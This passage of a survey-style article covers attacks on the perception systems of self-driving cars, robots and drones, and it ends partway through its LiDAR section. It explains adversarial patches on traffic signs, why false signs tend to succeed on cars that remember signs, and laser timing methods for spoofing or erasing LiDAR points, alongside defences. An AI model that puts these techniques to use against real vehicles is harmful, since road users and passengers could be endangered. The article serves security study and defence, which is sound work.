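# Security of AI in cars, robots and drones that act on sensor data

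## How machines that sense and act work, and where they can be attacked

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and drones that navigate on their own use computers to turn sensor readings into movement, without waiting for a person to approve each action. Researchers often call such systems embodied AI. Securing them means preventing an adversary from making them move wrongly, stopping them, copying what they record or taking them over. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, such as fixing software flaws and protecting passwords and keys. The rest is needed because these machines have to act on light, sound and radio waves, which anyone nearby can also produce.

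Safety engineers have worked on these machines for longer than security researchers have, but they deal mostly with accidents. A sensor that fails once in a million hours may be good enough when its failures are random, but it is less reliable if an attacker can choose when it fails.

How much a failure matters depends partly on whether a person is there to catch it. The engineering society SAE grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a car that drives itself anywhere). At level 2, software steers and brakes while a driver watches the road. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are level 4, meaning they drive themselves within set areas and conditions.

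### One pedestrian, one braking

The autonomy stack is the chain of software that turns sensor readings into movement. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes the same five parts in cars, ground robots and drones. Perception identifies the objects around the machine, and localization works out where the machine is. Prediction estimates where other things on the road will go next. Planning picks a path, and control turns the path into commands for motors, steering and brakes.

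Suppose a car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 12 metres to stop the car. That leaves the software 8 metres, a little over half a second, to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, which is too little time for a remote operator to help.

Several sensors register the pedestrian at about the same moment, each measuring something different. A camera measures the colour and brightness of the light falling on each pixel, but it doesn't measure distance directly. A neural network, trained on many labelled images, finds the patch of pixels that looks like a person and labels it. Cameras are cheap and can tell a red light from a green one. However, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov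 and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives their range as up to 100 metres and lists bad weather, weak light and poor distance estimates among their faults.

LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. The distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. For a pedestrian at 20 metres, the round trip takes about 133 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Thousands of these measurements form a cloud of 3D points that records shape accurately but not colour.

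Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures closing speed, because an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, an approach at 14 metres per second raises it by about 7 kilohertz. Radar works in fog and darkness, but its picture is coarse. A person crossing the road moves mostly sideways, so the closing speed is nearly the car's own speed, as it is for a lamp post. The radar return alone is therefore weak evidence for braking. Ultrasonic sensors, which time echoes of sound, reach about two metres and are used for parking.

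A car must also determine its position. A satellite navigation receiver measures when signals from several satellites arrive and calculates its position from the differences. It needs at least four satellites, since it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Tunnels block the signals and tall buildings reflect them, so a car that must identify its lane also compares camera or LiDAR data with a stored high-definition map. When other position data is missing, the car can track its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which combines accelerometers and gyroscopes. This unit needs no outside signal, so it is hard to deceive from a distance by radio, but its errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*, so an error of one centimetre per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the machine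 18 metres off after a minute.

The stack then combines these readings, a step called sensor fusion. A textbook method weights each estimate by the inverse of its expected squared error. If the LiDAR puts the pedestrian at 20 metres, give or take 10 centimetres, and the camera puts the same person at 23 metres, give or take 2 metres, the LiDAR's estimate counts 400 times as much, and the combined estimate is within a centimetre of the LiDAR's. This weighting is sensible, but it also means that a false reading from the most trusted sensor can outweigh accurate readings from the others.

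Systems also differ in when they combine sensor data. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) distinguishes designs that merge raw data or intermediate features from designs that interpret each sensor's data separately before combining the results. Merging early uses the data more fully, but a disturbance in one sensor's data can spread into the combined result before the system checks it. Separate results are easier to compare, but they miss some of what joint analysis would have found.

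Perception outputs a short description of what it detected, in this case a pedestrian with a position and a speed. Tracking links the detections from one frame to the next, so that the stack has one moving person instead of a series of unrelated detections. Prediction projects the movement forward and finds that the person's path will cross the car's. The planner computes a new trajectory, a sequence of positions and speeds that ends before the crossing point, and the controller converts it into a brake command.

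An attacker's false reading has to get through all of that before it changes how the car moves, so an error in one component is weak evidence that the machine is dangerous.

This account describes the standard, modular design. Some newer systems train one large network to handle most of the steps from images to driving commands, which leaves fewer places to inspect intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues left those systems out of their survey.

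Makers disagree about how many sensors a car needs. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR for Tesla, compared with 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars for the newest system from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Baidu's sixth-generation robotaxi has 38 to 40 sensors in all. If a pattern fools the cameras, LiDAR readings may contradict them in a Waymo, but a Tesla has no LiDAR. But every extra sensor is also one more input that somebody can interfere with. A test result on one maker's car is therefore weak evidence about another's until someone repeats the test there.

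### The same chain in robots and drones

Ground robots and drones mostly work in places without lanes. Zhang and colleagues describe them as machines that keep re-estimating their position, plan towards a known goal and avoid obstacles as they appear. A wheeled robot estimates its position by combining a count of its wheel turns with data from motion sensors, and often from cameras or LiDAR. It does less forecasting than a car, which has to follow traffic and predict what other drivers will do.

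Unlike a car or most ground robots, a drone falls if it stops correcting itself. Its innermost control loop depends heavily on the inertial unit and runs very fast, at 400 cycles a second in the widely used PX4 flight software, while an outer loop follows the route at 100 to 250 cycles a second. A car that loses satellite navigation can still use lane markings and a map, or stop at the kerb. A drone over open water may have no other way to fix its position, and it cannot simply stop. Ground robots usually can stop, although a legged robot that loses power may topple onto someone beside it.

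### What the machine adds to the model

A chatbot is roughly a model on its maker's servers and an interface to reach it. A robotaxi service needs many more parts, and each one gives an attacker another target.

The sensors are the first part exposed to attack, because they constantly take in input from strangers. On-board chips process the sensor data, since a machine that must react within half a second has no time to send the data to a distant server and wait for a reply. Baidu's robotaxi carries hardware rated at up to 1,200 trillion operations per second. Because the model is stored in the car, anyone who buys or steals the car also gets the model. A patient engineer with access to the chip may be able to copy the model and then look for its mistakes in private.

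A car may also depend on a stored map. If the map is wrong, because an attacker altered it or nobody kept it up to date, the car can misjudge which lane it is in even when its sensors work perfectly.

Attackers can also target the data that passes between a car and its maker. Cars send back recordings, especially of situations they handled badly, and the maker trains the next model on them. An attacker who can insert chosen examples into the recordings may be able to teach the model a mistake, which researchers call data poisoning. The recordings are also worth stealing in themselves, because a fleet that films every street it drives records a great many people. The maker's cloud services store the recordings and dispatch the cars, and over-the-air updates (new software sent to machines over a network) deliver the retrained model. Issuing a malicious update would be the most efficient attack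 on this list, so makers sign their updates cryptographically. This lets a car reject software from anyone without the signing key, but it also makes the key a target for theft.

The last addition is remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise or direct a vehicle when it sends a request for help. Attackers can then target office networks and staff accounts, and can deceive or impersonate the staff. An attacker without access to the vehicles themselves might still cut them off from this help.

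### Five entry points

Gupta and Passerone divide an adversary's access into physical, remote and privileged. To compare real cases, it is more useful to ask where the attack enters, how close the attacker must be, and how many machines one successful attack reaches.

**The signal a sensor receives.** The attacker sends the sensor energy of the kind it detects, such as laser light for LiDAR or radio for a satellite receiver. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver processes as genuine. The transmitter must be within range, even if the attacker is not. A laser needs a line of sight, usually to one vehicle at a time. Radio is less selective, and a powerful jammer can block satellite navigation for every receiver over a wide area, including those of bystanders. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs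 as medium for LiDAR and medium to high for radar.

**The scene a sensor looks at.** An attacker can alter the scene so that a working sensor reports something misleading, for instance by putting an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make an image model err, on a traffic sign. Gupta and Passerone rate this as the easiest kind of attack on a camera and list a print as the typical equipment. Computing a pattern that works outdoors, however, takes much more skill than sticking it up. The attacker has to visit the place but need not stay. One altered sign can affect every susceptible car that passes it, but no cars on other streets. Cars in one fleet tend to run the same model, so a pattern that works on one will probably work on the others. An attacker can also place written words in view of a robot that takes instructions in language.

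**The machine's own software and radios.** Cars and robots have Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, mobile data, phone apps and service ports, and ordinary security flaws turn up in all of them. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists default passwords and unencrypted communications among the weaknesses. An attacker must be within some tens of metres to use Bluetooth and needs physical access to use a service port, but can exploit a flaw in an internet-facing service remotely. A break-in normally compromises one machine, but the same flaw usually exists in every machine of that model, so the attacker can repeat the attack on others, or automate it if the machines can connect to one another.

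**The maker's cloud.** An attacker can break into the maker's servers from another continent, and a single break-in may expose recordings from the whole fleet and perhaps let the attacker send it commands. The attacker can get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server, as regularly happens at other companies, and needs no specially designed pattern or laser. How much control the attacker gains depends on which commands the maker allows its servers to send to vehicles, which outsiders seldom know.

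An attacker can compromise a machine through its supply chain before it is sold, by tampering with chips, sensors, code libraries or models trained by other firms. Dede and colleagues single out third-party pre-trained models and dedicated AI modules as additions to the car industry's already complicated supply chain. The attacker needs no contact with the finished machine, and a hidden fault reaches every unit that contains the tainted part. These attacks are slow, so they suit patient organizations. The suspect may also be the manufacturer itself, or a government that can give it orders. Signed updates offer no protection in that case, because the suspect controls the signing key.

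Attacks that require the attacker to be nearby tend to reach few machines, with satellite jamming as the large exception, while attacks that reach whole fleets can be launched from anywhere. The research surveyed here focuses more on attacks from nearby. Zhang and colleagues excluded network attacks, and Gupta and Passerone covered only vision. Both are reasonable limits for a survey, but a reader who judged danger by the number of papers would think mostly about stickers and lasers, and would probably rank the threats in the wrong order.

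The number of machines a fleet-wide attack could reach is easiest to state for robotaxis. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and aims to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Growth on that scale also requires more remote operators, as Stumpf (2026) notes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Often nobody is inside the car to notice that something is wrong, since nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger, according to state regulator data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

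Humanoid robots are harder to count. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) cite other market researchers' estimates of about 19,100 and nearly 25,000, respectively. According to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone. Definitions may explain part of the spread. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) describes a dispute between the two largest makers, both Chinese, over whether a robot with a human torso on wheels is a humanoid.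 About 20,000 is a fair working figure for shipments in the half-year, but the number of robots in use may differ.

A fleet count like this does not suit military drones, because many of the small ones in Ukraine fly once and never return. Production and losses matter more than the number in service on a given day.

### Who attacks, and for what

Xing and colleagues sort attackers by what they know, although sorting them by motive would work at least as well. A white-box attacker knows the model's full design, a black-box attacker can only feed the system inputs and observe its outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between.

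Most published attacks come from security researchers, who want results that other people can check. They work on their own car or a simulator, with permission and plenty of time, and they like to demonstrate a missed stop sign or a crash because everyone agrees that such failures matter. Their work shows which attacks are possible, but not how often anyone carries them out. In 2021 Dede and colleagues wrote that the security of AI in autonomous vehicles was still confined to theory and laboratory experiments, and warned that wider deployment could quickly change that.

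A vandal usually wants to stop the vehicle, which is easy and requires no knowledge of neural networks. A robotaxi brakes to avoid hitting a person 20 metres ahead, whatever that person intends, so a vandal can strand it by standing in the road.

Criminals need a way to turn access into money. They could steal the vehicle or its cargo, stop a fleet and demand a ransom, or sell what the cameras recorded. They might also want a robot only for its computer and network connection. A robot on an office network is a computer behind the firewall, so it may serve as a foothold, a first compromised device from which to reach the others. Xing and colleagues cite the Mirai botnet, which took over internet-connected devices with weak passwords and used them to flood other systems with traffic. A robot with a default password could be used the same way, and its owner might not notice.

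States can be patient attackers, because an intelligence service may value years of street recordings, or a hidden way to stop a rival's cars in a crisis, far more than causing a single crash that would reveal its access. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a state has such access, because a successful operation looks much like no operation until someone uses the access to disrupt cars.

An army in wartime has less reason to hide. It wants the enemy's drone to miss its target, crash or, best of all, land intact, so that engineers can take it apart and learn which signals it depends on. Spoofing satellite signals can bring a drone down intact, and Xing and colleagues cite a civilian drone that an attacker hijacked this way. If a drone is captured, the enemy may eventually obtain any secret stored on board, including the model.

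## Altered traffic signs and the cameras that read them

Many ordinary cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the result on the dashboard. Some also adjust their speed in response. Signs are easy to tamper with because they stand unguarded beside public roads, and researchers have been altering them to fool cameras since about 2017. Their reported success rates range from zero to nearly 100%, and much of the difference depends on whether they attacked an image model on its own or the complete system in a production car.

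### Why a small printed change can work

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, computes a score for each kind of sign, and picks the kind with the highest score. A small sign classifier may take images of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Suppose each number pushes the score for "stop" up or down by 0.1 per unit. If someone changes every number by 0.02, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score moves by about 0.1. If each change is instead made in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 6. The two pictures look almost equally normal to a person. Real networks are less regular, but for small changes they behave similarly enough for this to work, and anyone who has the model can compute which way to change each number.

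Patterns added to a sign to fool a car's vision system can easily fail. The car's camera views the sign from changing distances and angles, in sun or shade, through a lens that blurs it, and printing alters some of the colours. Early patterns often stopped working after minor changes of view, and some researchers concluded that they posed little danger to cars.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by including the changes of view in the calculation. They called the method expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered image *x′* that maximizes

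E[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) − *λ* · *d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*)) ], with *t* drawn at random from *T*.

*T* is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and *t* is one of them, such as a certain distance, tilt and brightness. *t*(*x′*) is the altered image as the camera would receive it, and *t*(*x*) is the original under the same conditions. *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*)) is the probability that the model assigns to *y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The function *d* measures how different *t*(*x′*) and *t*(*x*) look, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about that difference. E means the average over many random draws of *t*. A pattern scores well only if it fools the model across most of the range while staying close to the original.

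Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed to fool an image classifier, then photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. They also found that the wider the range of conditions a pattern has to work in, the more it generally has to change the object. A pattern that works outdoors is therefore usually visible, and the attacker has to make it look harmless.

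### From a laboratory classifier to a car on a track

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues disguised their attack as graffiti. They designed the pattern to work on average across real photographs of signs and simulated changes to them, confined it to a few sticker-shaped areas, and added a penalty for colours printers can't reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier read it as "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the video frames.

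These became some of the best-known results in the field, but it is easy to read too much into them. Eykholt and colleagues had built both classifiers themselves and knew every detail of them. The classifiers also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign in a whole street scene, using a different kind of model called an object detector. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recorded the objection that such signs did not yet endanger detectors, but added that detectors have weaknesses of their own. Eykholt and colleagues left detectors out of the 2017 paper and later extended their method to one.

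Two years later, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman tested printed signs on a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They had no access to the car's model, so they computed patterns on their own classifiers and hoped these would also fool the car's. Patterns often transfer this way because models trained for the same task tend to pick up similar cues, but the team expected fewer than 5% to work. To avoid printing hundreds of failures, they showed about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs on a television, photographed them from several positions, and kept those that fooled a separate classifier in over 90% of the views where it could read the clean sign. They then selected from these by hand, printed the chosen signs at full size, and drove past them on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h.

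In tests by Morgulis and colleagues, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. All the printed signs had already passed a demanding filter, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how often an untested pattern would work. The figure also depends on the scoring, because they counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it but as a success if the sign-reading system froze for about a minute. They had not expected the freezing and could not explain it.

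### Thirty combinations on four cars

For several years nobody knew whether that car was typical. To find out, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They label the cars C1 to C4 and disclose only that the four are among these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read speed limits, and C2 reads both, which makes five functions to attack.

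Wang and colleagues tried to hide real signs from the cars with the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. The methods were RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues; SIB, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019; and FTE, published in 2022 by Jia and colleagues, who had reported that it worked on one unnamed production car. None of the three groups had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks and checked that their versions performed about as well as the originals or better. They computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns. They tested each pattern against five functions, running each of the 30 combinations three times on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

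| Attack, and detector used to compute it | C1 stop | C2 stop | C2 speed limit | C3 speed limit | C4 speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
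| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All four cars read the unaltered signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models. Both successes were on C2's stop-sign function, and neither method worked on the same car's speed-limit function. FTE, which had the best published record, did not fool any of the cars.

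In a more alarming announcement, the team's university, UC Irvine (2025), wrote that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. But in the four-car test, the team tried only to hide signs, and all four were ordinary cars with a driver.

The reassuring reading of these results has three weaknesses. With only three runs per test, a pattern that works half the time would still fail every run in one case out of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested one model from each of four. More importantly, the 6.67% is an average over cars, and an attacker doesn't pick a car at random. Someone who bought a C2 and tried the same six patterns would have found two that hid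 a stop sign in every run.

### A car that remembers the sign

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found that some cars act on signs that are no longer visible. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 still acted on the hidden sign in every trial, while C1 never did. The team calls this spatial memorization, meaning that the car stores the type of sign and its location and clears them only after driving past. Ordinary object tracking typically holds a detection for three seconds at most.

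Memory of this kind can make it easier for an attacker to get a false sign accepted than to keep a real one from being recognized. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames during the approach and one reading is enough for the car to remember a sign. A sticker that causes a misreading in each frame with probability 0.9 has to work in all 20 frames to hide the real sign. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A false sign has to be accepted in only one frame. If that happens in each frame with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

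Real frames are correlated, though. At 20 frames a second and 30 mph, a car moves about 70 centimetres between frames. The print, the light and the model are the same, and the angle hardly changes, so a pattern that fools the model in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If the 20 frames behaved like four independent groups of five, hiding would succeed 66% of the time and the false sign 34%. If all 20 gave the same result, the figures would be 90% and 10%, and hiding would again have the advantage. The laps in the Negev, where a sign tended to work nearly every time or not at all, and the results of 3 of 3 and 0 of 3 in the four-car test suggest that the correlation is strong.

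Wang and colleagues deal with part of this by measuring success separately at each distance, the main way in which frames differ, and multiplying the results. In their tests, with full access to the target model, RP2 hid a stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over all distances was 56.8%, but the estimate with memory included was 6.6%. SIB fell from 87.1% to 45.1%. When the same method made false signs, the estimate was 87.6%. These estimates still depend on the assumption that the stretches of road are independent of one another, and on how quickly a car memorizes a sign, for which the team averaged over values from 0.05 seconds to one second, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

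Memory also does not explain the pattern of results on the four cars. Every attack on C1 failed even though it had no such memory, while C2, the only car that any attack fooled, did have it. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggest memorization as one possible major factor, but something else must have defeated the attacks on C1 at least. Most likely, the patterns did not transfer to its model.

A car can also display a sign too late to obey it. If a car first recognizes a stop sign from 10 metres away, the attack counts as a failure because the car displayed the sign before passing it. But at 30 mph, the car could not quite stop in that distance, even with hard braking. An attack on a vehicle that brakes by itself could therefore succeed by hiding the sign until late in the approach.

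### False signs on production cars

If memory favours false signs, attacks that create them should work better on real cars than attacks that hide real signs did. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested this in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), using two commercial systems from leading brands. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo to a person but that a detector recognises as a particular sign. They drove each car past the posters ten times per scenario while a passenger watched the display, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction well, but two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

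Part of the explanation is that people and detectors rely on different features. When Ma and colleagues removed the word from a generated stop sign, people recognized it as a stop sign in 19% of cases, while the detector still did so in 82%. Removing the shape instead cut the detector's rate to 62%. A detector can therefore mistake a red octagon with a ghost painted on it for a stop sign, even if a pedestrian would take it for a joke. The disguise is far from perfect. Of 121 people asked, 21% thought the attack images contained a real sign, and only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

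All these car tests recorded what the sign-reading system reported, and none showed a production car braking because of a pattern. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where their false stop sign halted the car in all ten runs. Older patterns never stopped it, because the detector recognized them only at close range, too late to affect the driving. Few studies follow an attack through to the car's behaviour. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 papers that traced an attack to a failure of the whole vehicle. They had discarded most of the results by publication venue, so the true number is probably higher, though still small.

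No test of altered signs on a production car seems to have appeared in 2026 so far. Researchers have instead been finding new ways to alter what the camera sees. Gupta and Passerone cite attacks using reflected sunlight, shadows, and patches that show up in headlights at night. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) put a spinning display of invisible infrared lights in front of real signs and fooled image classifiers at 5 to 20 metres. With the lights off, the classifiers read the speed-limit sign correctly at every distance, so the display wasn't simply blocking the view. The trade outlet Automotive Testing Technology International describes patterns that imitate ordinary wear, which researchers tested on photographs of printed signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used prints on A4 paper, much smaller than a road sign. Given the four-car study, these attacks are best seen as candidates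 for testing on a car.

### Defences

To make sign recognition more robust, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trained four classifiers with help from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. With patches on a real speed-limit sign, correct readings rose from 6 out of 16 to 12 out of 16. The longest distance tested was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. A serious attacker would also compute patches to defeat the new defence, which the test did not include.

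Filters that look for suspicious patches have a different problem, because real signs are also bold printed patterns. One filter that Ma and colleagues tried cut their attack's success to 44%, but also cut detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another kept 97% of genuine signs but let 83% of the attacks through. A third defence, which checks whether an image's meaning agrees with its label, caught the patterns without text but missed those with text. Ma and colleagues conclude that models should give more weight to the words on signs, so that an attacker would have to print something people can also read. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes changing the signs themselves, which might help but would require replacing signs on a very large number of roads.

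Map data looks more promising. A car that has a junction's stop sign on its map can stop there whatever the camera detects, and it should be able to recognise a 5 km/h limit on a motorway as implausible. LiDAR helps less, since it doesn't record colour. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 of them, including all those they tested, the public documentation mentions only cameras. Some may use maps without advertising it. Maps played no part in the four-car results, because the test signs had just been put up on a car park roof and weren't on any map.

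A designer who adds a map must also decide what the car does when the map and the camera give different speed limits. A car that always uses the map's limit will drive through new roadworks at the old speed. A car that uses the lower of the two limits is safe against a hidden sign, as long as the map is current, but a false sign with a low limit can still slow it down. A sensible compromise might be to accept an unexpected limit but slow down gradually, which would remove much of the danger of a false 5 km/h sign.

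The driver is the other check, and is best at catching a sign hidden from the camera. A person who is watching the road, and not trusting the car to do it, can read a stop sign with stickers on it and brake. The driver has less time to react to a false sign. If the car brakes sharply on a fast road, the driver behind also has to react, without having seen any reason to brake. A robotaxi lacks this check, and Morgulis, Wang, Ma and their colleagues did not test one.

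### What the attacker gains over removing the sign

Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can unscrew it, cover it with a bag or turn it round. This requires no AI model or printer, and it works on every make of car and on human drivers. A computed sticker that fooled one car model in four seems to take much more work for a worse result.

Putting stickers on a sign is easier to conceal than removing it. People notice a missing stop sign and report it, but one with a few stickers may stay up for months, and after a crash the stickers look like vandalism. The attack is also selective, since human drivers carry on as normal while the affected cars respond wrongly. Neither advantage would be much use to a vandal or a thief, but selectivity could suit someone who wanted one manufacturer's cars to look unsafe.

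False signs are more useful to an attacker than altered ones, because the attacker never has to touch a real sign. Ma and colleagues point out that a pattern that cameras read as a sign could go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, and a van can bring it to a particular car on a particular road. A well-made counterfeit speed-limit sign is simpler and would probably fool more cars, but other drivers and the police would see it. The disguised pattern is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to cause a sudden stop and leave nothing that a witness would recognize as a sign. That attacker would still have to find out which cars respond to the pattern, most reliably by buying or renting one and driving it past the pattern first.

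## Lasers aimed at LiDAR, and when a false reading moves the car

An attacker with a laser can fool a car's LiDAR without altering anything in the scene, as a sticker on a road sign would. A roadside device sends the LiDAR infrared pulses like the ones it emits. The LiDAR may then detect a wall on an empty road or miss a person standing there. Researchers have done this in laboratories since 2015, and one team has done it to a car travelling at 60 km/h. It is much less clear how often such a false reading would make a complete self-driving car brake or crash.

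### How a receiver picks up a false point

A LiDAR calculates distance from a laser pulse's round-trip time *t* as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so each metre of distance adds about 6.7 nanoseconds. The echo from a wall 60 metres away arrives after 400 nanoseconds. If a pulse from another source reaches the receiver 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the same formula gives 20 metres. A simple receiver accepts any pulse of the right wavelength, so the point cloud gains a false point 20 metres away.

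The LiDAR can lose a real point in the same step. When two pulses arrive after one shot, the sensor usually calculates the distance from the stronger one, so a stronger false pulse replaces the wall's echo. An attacker can use this to make all the points on a pedestrian appear far away, or so close that the sensor discards them as below its minimum range.

The easiest way to get the timing right is to wait for the LiDAR's pulse and then send one back. If the attacker is at distance *a* and sends the pulse after a delay *τ*, the LiDAR computes a distance of *a* + *cτ*/2. The delay can't be negative, so the false point can't be nearer than the attacker. To place a point nearer, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR's next pulse will arrive and send one before it does. This is possible with older LiDARs because they scan in a fixed pattern. The prediction has to be accurate, because an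 error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

### Ten years of attack and defence

Petit and colleagues demonstrated the wait-and-answer method in 2015 from one metre away. In 2017 Shin and colleagues synchronized their laser with a LiDAR's scan from 5 metres away, and also made real points disappear. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, list eight earlier physical experiments of this kind. None worked from more than 15 metres away or on a car passing the attacker at more than 5 km/h.

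To fake a car with a few false points, an attacker needs the model that interprets the points to report one, so Cao and colleagues in 2019 and Sun and colleagues in 2020 attacked that model. A useful detector has to recognise a distant or half-hidden car from only a few points. Zhang and colleagues credit both groups with making a detector report an object from a few well-placed points, so the attacker does not have to reproduce the whole vehicle. Sun's group also worked on defences that use occlusion. A solid car 10 metres ahead blocks the laser from reaching the road behind it, so if the LiDAR still receives echoes from there, the car is probably false.

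LiDARs on the same road can pick up one another's pulses, and two features that sensor makers added to prevent this also hinder attackers. With timing randomization, the LiDAR shifts each shot by a small random amount. If the shift can be up to 100 nanoseconds, an attacker who tries to fake a flat wall by sending pulses on a predicted schedule produces points scattered over 15 metres of depth. With pulse fingerprinting, the LiDAR sends two pulses for each measurement, varies the gap between them at random, and accepts only an echo with the same gap. Makers don't publish the details, but Sato and colleagues measured paired pulses with varying gaps on two commercial sensors.

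In 2024 an overlapping team published a way around the randomization that requires no prediction. Their laser fires so rapidly that false pulses keep arriving while the LiDAR is waiting for echoes. Each LiDAR shot then yields a nearly random distance, and the points that outlined a person scatter into noise. This lets an attacker erase a real wall, but not draw a fake one. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that this high-frequency removal attack deleted almost all points across 80 degrees of the LiDAR's view. But the attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against fingerprinting.

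For the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues looked at why it ever succeeded. They suspected that two of the attacker's pulses sometimes happen to have the right gap. If the receiver tolerates an error of *T*α in the gap and the attack pulses arrive *T*A apart, the chance of a match in the ideal case is

*p* = min(1, *T*α / *T*A).

Halving the spacing between the laser's pulses doubles the chance that one matches a given LiDAR shot, until every shot is matched. But firing faster makes the laser hotter and weaker, and a false pulse weaker than the real echo has no effect. The team's new version therefore fires only during the part of each sweep that covers the target, so the laser can cool during the rest of the sweep.

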